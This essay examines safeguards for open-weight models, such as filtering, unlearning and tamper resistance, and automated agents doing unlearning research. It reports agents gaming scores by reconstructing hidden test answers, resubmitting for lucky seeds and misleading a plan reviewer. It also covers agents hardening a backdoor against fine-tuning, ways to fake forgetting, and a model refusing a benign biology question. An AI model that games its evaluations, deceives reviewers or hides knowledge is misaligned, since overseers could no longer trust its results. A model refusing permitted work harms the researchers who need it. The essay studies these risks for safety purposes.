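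However, Thinking Machines cites the work of O'Brien and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues as early evidence that such removal may be possible. It writes, "Each new defense lets us open models that were previously too risky to release." The company also counts improvements outside the model as defenses, such as fixing vulnerable software before attackers find it, but it says that better safety research will lead it to publish more capable models. It also has a commercial reason to publish them, since it runs a service called Tinker on which customers adapt Inkling to their own needs.

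The company's plan would at least reveal some problems before a release became irreversible. The company would first let a limited group use a model through its servers, then give the public monitored access, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. At an intermediate stage, some users could fine-tune the model while the company watched for misuse and could still withdraw access.

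Time for testing matters because safeguards can fail soon after they are announced. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR in August 2024, and by December Qi and colleagues had shown that fairly simple changes to the fine-tuning could defeat it. If a company had trusted TAR and published a dangerous model in those four months, the model would still be in circulation.

### Marginal and absolute risk

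OpenAI and Thinking Machines both considered marginal risk, the harm a new model makes possible beyond what attackers can already do with other open models. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is available. But small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. Suppose each new open model gives attackers 3 points more help than the best earlier one, and every developer considers 3 points acceptable. After ten releases, the total has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

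The choice between these standards affects how much a safeguard matters. Under a purely marginal standard, one careless release can make later ones look acceptable even if they have no safeguards. Under an absolute limit, a developer can't justify a release by pointing to what others have published. It has to make the model less dangerous or keep it private, so a safeguard is much more likely to determine whether the model is released.

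### Would developers publish anyway?

Many developers publish capable models without claiming that their safeguards would survive tampering. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation for ten of the most popular language model families from 2025, each from a different organization. Six developers at least briefly mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. The paper cautions that a developer may use a method without mentioning it. But a developer that relied on tamper resistance to justify a release would have an obvious reason to advertise it.

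Developers of biological models make even fewer such claims. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that only 1.4% of biological models other than large language models have any safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models. Evo 2 and ESM3-open are therefore exceptions in their field.

Recent American policy doesn't require claims of tamper resistance either. In August 2026, the White House gave AI companies a framework for voluntary review of advanced models before release. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that these models might face review later if their capabilities increased sharply. The exemption therefore seems to depend on how capable a model is, not on whether its safeguards resist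 tampering. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the government still hadn't published the framework in October, so the details remain uncertain.

European policy gives safeguards a somewhat larger role. Özcan and colleagues describe a voluntary code of practice that encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, because they can't easily monitor misuse afterwards. Under such a code, a claim of tamper resistance could help a developer show that it had acted responsibly, but the developer might have released the model without that claim.

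All this suggests that safeguards have had little effect on releases so far. But averages can mislead here, because developers differ both in how cautious they are and in how capable their private models are. A rough measure of the spillover from one release is

spillover = change in the chance of release × months by which the model is ahead of the best open one

Suppose a developer that publishes nearly everything has a model one month ahead of the best open one, and a safeguard raises the chance of release from 95% to 97%. The spillover is 0.02 months, or less than a day. Now suppose a more cautious developer has a model six months ahead, and a safeguard raises the chance of release from 10% to 60%. The spillover is three months. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a safeguard could matter a great deal even if most developers ignored it.

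The cautious developer is the more important case because the most capable models are mostly closed. The Counterfactual notes that the best open-weight models are Chinese and leading Western companies increasingly keep their strongest models private. If one of those companies trusted a safeguard enough to release one of these models, the effect could be larger than that of many routine releases.

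The formula measures how much sooner the public gets an ability, not how much sooner someone develops it. Publishing a model mainly helps companies and researchers who are well behind its developer. It doesn't immediately make the developer's strongest competitors more capable, since they have similar models.

An open release can also contribute to capabilities research even if nobody modifies the model, because other developers can train new models on its output. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models in the final phase of training Inkling, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

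### Can safer open models displace riskier ones?

Defenders of open release can reply that without a protected open model, people would often use an unprotected one from another developer. If a filtered model is good enough, companies may build on it instead, and fewer products would then contain hazardous knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally bring out.

This helps much less against deliberate misuse. A company choosing a model for customer service may not care whether it contains virology knowledge, but someone who wants to build a weapon can choose one that does, and earlier models remain available. In the table of made-up scores, the most dangerous open model stays at 30 points even if the safeguard works.

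Displacement could protect against such people in the longer run if most developers adopted strong safeguards. Unprotected models would remain available but become outdated, so an attacker would have to choose between an old model with the relevant knowledge and a much better one without it. A single developer that kept publishing strong unprotected models could prevent this. Özcan and colleagues make the related point that when one company considers a model too dangerous to open, another can release a comparable one after minimal evaluation.

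### The benefits of open release

Wider release has benefits that a count of spillover leaves out. *Open Technical Problems* says that DeepSeek R1 allowed independent researchers to do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Thinking Machines adds that people discovered how easily refusals can be removed only because they could study open weights directly. Much of the research on removing knowledge also depended on open weights. Łucki and colleagues, for instance, had to change the weights to show that unlearned knowledge returns after fine-tuning on a few examples.

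Open models can also help scientists when closed models refuse to answer. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models how a treatment that breaks open human cells works in tests for infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from two of them, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one grader, so it shows that such refusals happen but not how common they are.

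The example also shows a drawback of making open models safer. The open models could answer because they knew a lot of biology or could understand the papers they found. A broad filter might have weakened these abilities, leaving the scientist without an alternative to the closed model. A narrower filter preserves more of this benefit but provides less protection.

It's hard to say how large the benefits are overall. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models, so they drew on estimates for open science and open-source software, which may not apply. Someone who thinks openness is very valuable could accept that safeguards lead to wider release and see this as a reason to develop them. They would then have to argue that the benefits of the additional releases, together with the misuse that the safeguards prevent, outweigh the harm, because they could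 no longer justify the work by saying that it avoids spreading capabilities.

### What would show that a safeguard changed a decision?

The best evidence would come from running the same attack on a model with and without the safeguard, then comparing each version's most dangerous result with a limit the developer had set in advance.

| Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | What this suggests |
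|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | Below the limit | The developer would have published the model anyway |
| Above the limit | Below the limit | The safeguard changed the decision |
| Above the limit | Above the limit | The safeguard was not enough to allow release |

Gpt-oss probably belongs in the first row, although OpenAI never trained an unfiltered version to check. Training a large model twice would be expensive, but a developer that had filtered its data could continue training a copy on the documents it had removed. If the copy exceeded the limit and the filtered model did not, the filter would have kept the model below it. The same experiment would show roughly what an attacker with equally good text could achieve. Testing unlearning or tamper-resistant training would take much less money, because the developer would already have the model from before that training.

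A developer has to set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise it can always find a standard that the protected model meets and the unprotected one doesn't. Records from the people who made the decision would also help, especially if those people had rejected an earlier version and approved the same model after someone added a safeguard. Thinking Machines has said it will publish a more detailed framework, including when it would stop a release, which should make its later decisions easier to judge.

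A developer's response to a broken safeguard might be the most convincing evidence. Suppose a company cited tamper resistance when it published a model, and outside researchers then undid the safeguard in an afternoon. If the company kept its next model private for that reason, that would suggest the safeguard had influenced the first release. If it published the next model anyway, its claims about tamper resistance probably hadn't mattered much.

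## What happens when AI agents do this research?

AI systems can already invent and test unlearning methods faster than people can check whether the results last. The clearest example is EvoMU, Batorski and Swoboda's automated search for unlearning losses.

### Sixty-five losses in a day

The language model that writes the losses, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, has only four billion parameters. It writes ten losses as short Python functions and suggests how long to train with each. EvoMU trains a copy of the target model with every loss, scores the results and keeps the best five. It then gives the language model their code, training records and scores, and prompts it for five variations on each. Finally, it keeps the best three of those 25 and prompts for ten variations on each, for a total of 65 losses. A run takes 10 to 20 hours on two graphics chips, or about 9 to 18 minutes per loss.

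Some of the early loss functions made no sense. A few even made the target model more likely to give the answers it was supposed to forget, but they scored badly and none reached the final round.

These are some of the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. SimNPO is a form of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version. The last column averages the other two.

| Method | Share of WMDP biology questions wrong | MMLU | Average |
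|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.460 |
| Gradient difference | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.495 |
| SimNPO | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.595 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.620 |
| EvoMU, loss found for WMDP | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.640 |
| EvoMU, loss found for TOFU | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.645 |

Random guessing gives an error rate of 0.75, so EvoMU's loss function reached the usual target. SimNPO reached it too but did much more damage to general knowledge. EvoMU's loss function still lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points. Because random guessing also scores 25% on MMLU, the model lost 30% of its accuracy above chance, which few developers would accept.

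Batorski and Swoboda describe EvoMU's losses as novel, but the one it found for WMDP is an old method with new settings:

WMDP loss = 1.5 × average of (log *p* − log *p*₀) over the forget set − average of (log *p* − log *p*₀) over the retain set

As before, *p* is the current model's probability for the correct answer and *p*₀ is the original model's. The original model doesn't change during training, so the *p*₀ terms only add a constant to the loss and don't affect the weights. Without them, the loss is gradient difference, with the forget set counting 1.5 times as much as the retain set. The loss found for TOFU simplifies in the same way, with a factor of 1.2. EvoMU's large advantage over ordinary gradient difference therefore probably comes from better settings, such as stopping after 300 steps. Such settings are useful for making a model unlearn virology, but they give capabilities researchers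 almost nothing they can use.

### What the score leaves out

EvoMU chooses which losses to keep by

selection score = ½ × general ability + ½ × forgetting

For WMDP, this is roughly the last column of the table. Both halves come from tests run right after unlearning, so a loss that only suppresses dangerous virology knowledge can score the same as one that erases it. If the suppressing loss lowers the MMLU score slightly less, EvoMU will keep it.

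The results from Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned treated models on five examples from the forget set, show that this can change which method scores best. The table applies EvoMU's formula to their figures and assumes that the attack leaves MMLU scores unchanged.

| Method | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| NPO | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Refusal training | 0.61 | 0.46 |

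The untreated model scores 0.47. RMU has the best score before the attack, but after the attack it does no better than the untreated model. An automated search would pick RMU if it used only the score from before the attack, and NPO if it used the score from after.

Another weakness of EvoMU's forgetting score is that the forget set was the WMDP biology questions themselves, whereas Li and colleagues used a collection of papers. A model can fall to chance-level accuracy on those questions by learning to avoid the right options, without losing the biology behind them. Batorski and Swoboda acknowledge more generally that optimizing for a benchmark can give misleading confidence if its metrics don't reflect real threats.

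### A test after the search

After the search, Batorski and Swoboda did test whether models could recover what they had forgotten. They fine-tuned models treated with EvoMU's loss, NPO and SimNPO for 1,000 steps each on a fifth of the forget set. The NPO and SimNPO models quickly regained accuracy. The EvoMU model barely changed for about 800 steps but then recovered too, and all three ended at similar levels. Batorski and Swoboda conclude that EvoMU forgets the material more thoroughly.

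The delay might be long enough to survive a customer's harmless fine-tuning. But the eventual recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still there, since practice on a fifth of the questions shouldn't teach a model the answers to the rest. (Some of the gain may come from the practiced questions, because the test covered WMDP biology as a whole.)

The delay may also come from the loss used for unlearning. Like gradient ascent, gradient difference keeps lowering the probability of a correct answer long after the model has stopped giving it. Fine-tuning then has to raise that probability a long way before the correct option overtakes the wrong ones, and accuracy hardly moves until it does. If so, the 800 steps reflect how far unlearning lowered the probability of the correct answers. Batorski and Swoboda also used a single, fairly low learning rate, whereas an attacker could try several,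 as Deeb and Roger did.

### Agents with more freedom

EvoMU's language model can write formulas but can't alter the data or the tests. Automated research agents have many more ways to raise a score. The best evidence about how they behave comes from studies of safety problems other than removing hazardous knowledge.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). This problem stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

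The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they didn't need the weak teacher. They trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. They worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

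In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested a setup closer to unlearning, in which agents had to raise a safety score while preserving general abilities. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and jailbreaks, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on MMLU, school mathematics or instruction following. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

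Under EvoMU's formula, ten more points on MMLU are worth as much as ten fewer on WMDP, so an agent could raise the score by making the model more capable. The capability floor gives no credit for that, which makes it a better rule for research that is supposed to avoid advancing capabilities. It would also have ruled out the loss function EvoMU found for WMDP, which lowered MMLU by 12 points, a drop large enough to detect with a few hundred questions.

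The agents in this study sometimes tried to cheat too. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, some for more than one reason. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. In ten, one built training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight, one tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Only the resubmissions produced any top-three results, and the researchers excluded every flagged method. But the monitor may have missed some cheating, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

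An agent could game a forget-and-retain score in several ways. It could rerun an unlearning method until a lucky seed brought WMDP accuracy down to 25%, or fill the retain set with questions that look like MMLU. It could also train the model to answer "A" to any four-option question that mentions a virus, which would bring the model close to chance on WMDP biology and barely affect most of MMLU. A user who asked the same question in ordinary sentences would still get the correct answer.

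Another team of alignment researchers has found such behavior easy to miss. They study the logs of runs in which four to six Claude agents compete on a leaderboard for about 16 hours. In one run, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought it had gone well. The logs showed that one agent had started optimizing for the hidden test and another had made more than ten nearly identical submissions to exploit the test's noise. The team found these episodes by pausing copies of the agents and asking what they were trying to do, but cautions that an agent could lie.

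### Fast feedback and lasting removal

Even an honest agent may end up working on methods that don't last, because those are the ones it can test quickly.

| Experiment | Time for one result | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| One EvoMU loss | 9 to 18 minutes | 2 |
| One method in Anthropic's August study | About 30 minutes of training | 1 |
| One filter, tested at the scale O'Brien and colleagues used | About 5 days | 128 |

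Testing one filter takes as many chip-hours as testing roughly 25,000 to 50,000 of EvoMU's losses. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but a more exact one would still show that testing a filter takes more computation.

An agent could test filters on much smaller models, but those may do too poorly on dangerous biology questions for a filter to make a visible difference. It could also score only the classifier, without training a model, but that measure misled Anthropic's researchers about which filter worked best.

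A short time limit can also make a good method look ineffective. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, found that gradient ascent worked much better during pretraining than after it. An agent with a finished model and 30 minutes could try it only after pretraining, and would reasonably conclude that it doesn't work.

Research benchmarks for agents tend to favor quick experiments for practical reasons. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, gave six agents 18 machine-learning tasks and required each experiment to finish within 40 minutes on one chip. One of the tasks was unlearning, and the agents made far more progress on it than on almost anything else. Their average gains on it ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 across all the tasks, where

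gain = (agent's score − starting score) / (best possible score − worst possible score)

A gain of 0.97 is possible only if the starting method scored close to the worst possible value and the agent's method close to the best. The result shows how easily agents can now raise an unlearning score, but it partly reflects a weak starting point and doesn't mean that they have nearly solved unlearning. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), an earlier set of research problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly on unlearning, and the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the starting methods and the top human entries.

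Even without any preference for suppression, agents will therefore probably favor less durable methods if people let them choose freely, limit their time and score models right after training. In the August study, the agents working on a problem mostly settled on the training method that dominated the published research, and sometimes switched when another scored better. In research on removing knowledge, many published methods alter a finished model, and an agent judged by the usual scores would have little reason to try other approaches.

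People can change this by assigning agents to filtering and paying for the experiments. But after a month, the unlearning agents will have produced thousands of results and the filtering agents only a handful, so a manager who compares them will be tempted to move the computing budget to unlearning.

### Would hidden recovery tests help?

The obvious remedy is to attack every treated model before scoring it. A separate program could fine-tune a copy of the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others, keeping both sets hidden from the agents. Sondej and colleagues did something similar in their automated search.

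Running the relearning test on every candidate is practical for unlearning. The loss EvoMU found for WMDP needed 300 training steps, and the relearning test took 1,000, so training and testing each candidate would take about 4.3 times as many steps as training alone. Even if the whole search slowed down by that much, it would take two to four days on the same two chips.

There is some evidence that hidden scores reduce cheating by agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI system repeatedly rewrote the code of a research agent. The agent could see a public score for its work, but the system kept a rewrite only if it raised a private score. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share of results that exploited the measure instead of achieving its purpose fell from 55% to 32%, which is still high. The researchers don't know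 which rewrites caused the drop.

A hidden test also stays hidden only if agents learn little from it. The agents that Wen and colleagues studied reconstructed test answers from scores alone, and they could do the same if they received a precise recovery score after every attempt. An occasional pass or fail would reveal much less. Wen and colleagues recommend a final check on entirely new datasets. For unlearning, that check should include new kinds of attack as well as new facts, because TAR looked robust until Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning schedule.

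The LessWrong post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* points out that fine-tuning is a good test of removal because it is hard to make hidden knowledge resist fine-tuning. If someone learned how to do that, a model might withhold hazardous facts on most prompts, reveal them when the prompt contained a password, and still pass the recovery test. An agent that spends weeks optimizing for recovery scores is searching for anything that resists fine-tuning, including ways to hide knowledge without removing it.

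Agents have already produced part of what such a model would need. In another run whose logs the alignment team studied, agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers) that would survive fine-tuning. They reached the maximum official score almost immediately. They then designed stronger attacks on their own and used them to improve the backdoor until random fine-tuning no longer removed it. The team repeated the run and got much the same result.

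That result is also encouraging, because the agents made the test harder without being asked. A company could have one group of agents remove knowledge and another try to recover it by fine-tuning the model, searching for passwords, or manipulating the model's internal activity. This should help the company choose between unlearning methods, but it wouldn't make filters faster to test, because each filter would still require pretraining a new model to attack.

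### The harness is useful for everything

All these projects need a harness, the software that lets a language model plan and run experiments, store the results and choose the next one. A harness that runs unlearning experiments can run many other kinds. In *FML-bench*, the same six agents that worked on unlearning also worked on ordinary machine-learning problems, such as learning from few examples.

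Improvements to a harness also seem to carry over to other tasks. Srikanth and colleagues' system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven. The final agent switched strategies when it got stuck and worked from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on *FML-bench*. On four sets of tasks that the system had not used to choose rewrites, the agent matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The four included *FML-bench* and weather forecasting, which is unlike any task the system had used to choose rewrites. If a safety team made the same improvements while working on unlearning, a capabilities team could use them right away.

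This makes the total spillover from an automated project roughly

total spillover = number of experiments × spillover per experiment + spillover from the harness

For unlearning, the spillover per experiment may be close to zero. But this doesn't reduce the last term, which can be large even if every treated model is worse than the original.

The agents' skill is harder to separate from capabilities than the software is. Wen and colleagues point out that automated research produces complete records, including the failures people rarely publish, and that these records are useful for training future agents. An agent trained on the records of 10,000 unlearning experiments would practice choosing learning rates, finding bugs and recognizing when a result is only noise. It would need the same skills to make a model better at programming. A company could keep the records away from its other agents,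 but its safety agents would still learn general research skills.

People also gain experience in managing research agents. Wen and colleagues report that agents did better without a fixed workflow, and that they progressed faster and got better results when each was given a different starting direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that the score on one problem fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when agents couldn't read each other's findings, though the researchers tried this only once. Anyone who manages research agents can use these lessons, and both teams published their code.

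How much this adds depends on who builds the harness first. EvoMU probably added very little, because it used an existing open-weight model and a familiar search method. Srikanth and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models searched for better preference-training losses, a similar idea applied to making better assistants. A safety team that uses its company's existing harness also adds little, and capabilities researchers can't use the chips while the team's experiments are running. The spillover would be much larger if a company that was holding back on automating capabilities research built an excellent harness for safety because it thought the work was harmless.

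It's also unclear how far these improvements can compound. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of the improved agents in charge of further rewriting, it did about as well as the human-designed agent, with average final scores of 0.780 and 0.782 over three runs each. Better harnesses may speed up research without leading to runaway self-improvement.

### Which research will speed up first?

One safety researcher has forecast that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. The forecast rates five areas of each kind on seven factors, including how clear the feedback is, how much the work depends on new insights and how much computing power it needs. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means easier to speed up, the capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Agent harnesses score highest, at 7.35. The ratings combine the researcher's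 judgment with that of several AI models, and the researcher calls the conclusions highly uncertain.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days.

The forecast doesn't cover unlearning or filtering. Unlearning would probably rate well, because it has clear scores and needs little computing power. Filtering would look more like improving pretraining, which the forecast rates at 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because the experiments need so much computation. So if the forecast is right about what makes research easy to automate, agents will speed up research on hiding knowledge long before they speed up research on keeping a model from learning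 it.

The same researcher suggests that companies could spend a month using each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. In that month, a company could test roughly 2,300 to 4,700 unlearning losses on two chips at EvoMU's pace, or about six filters on 128 chips.
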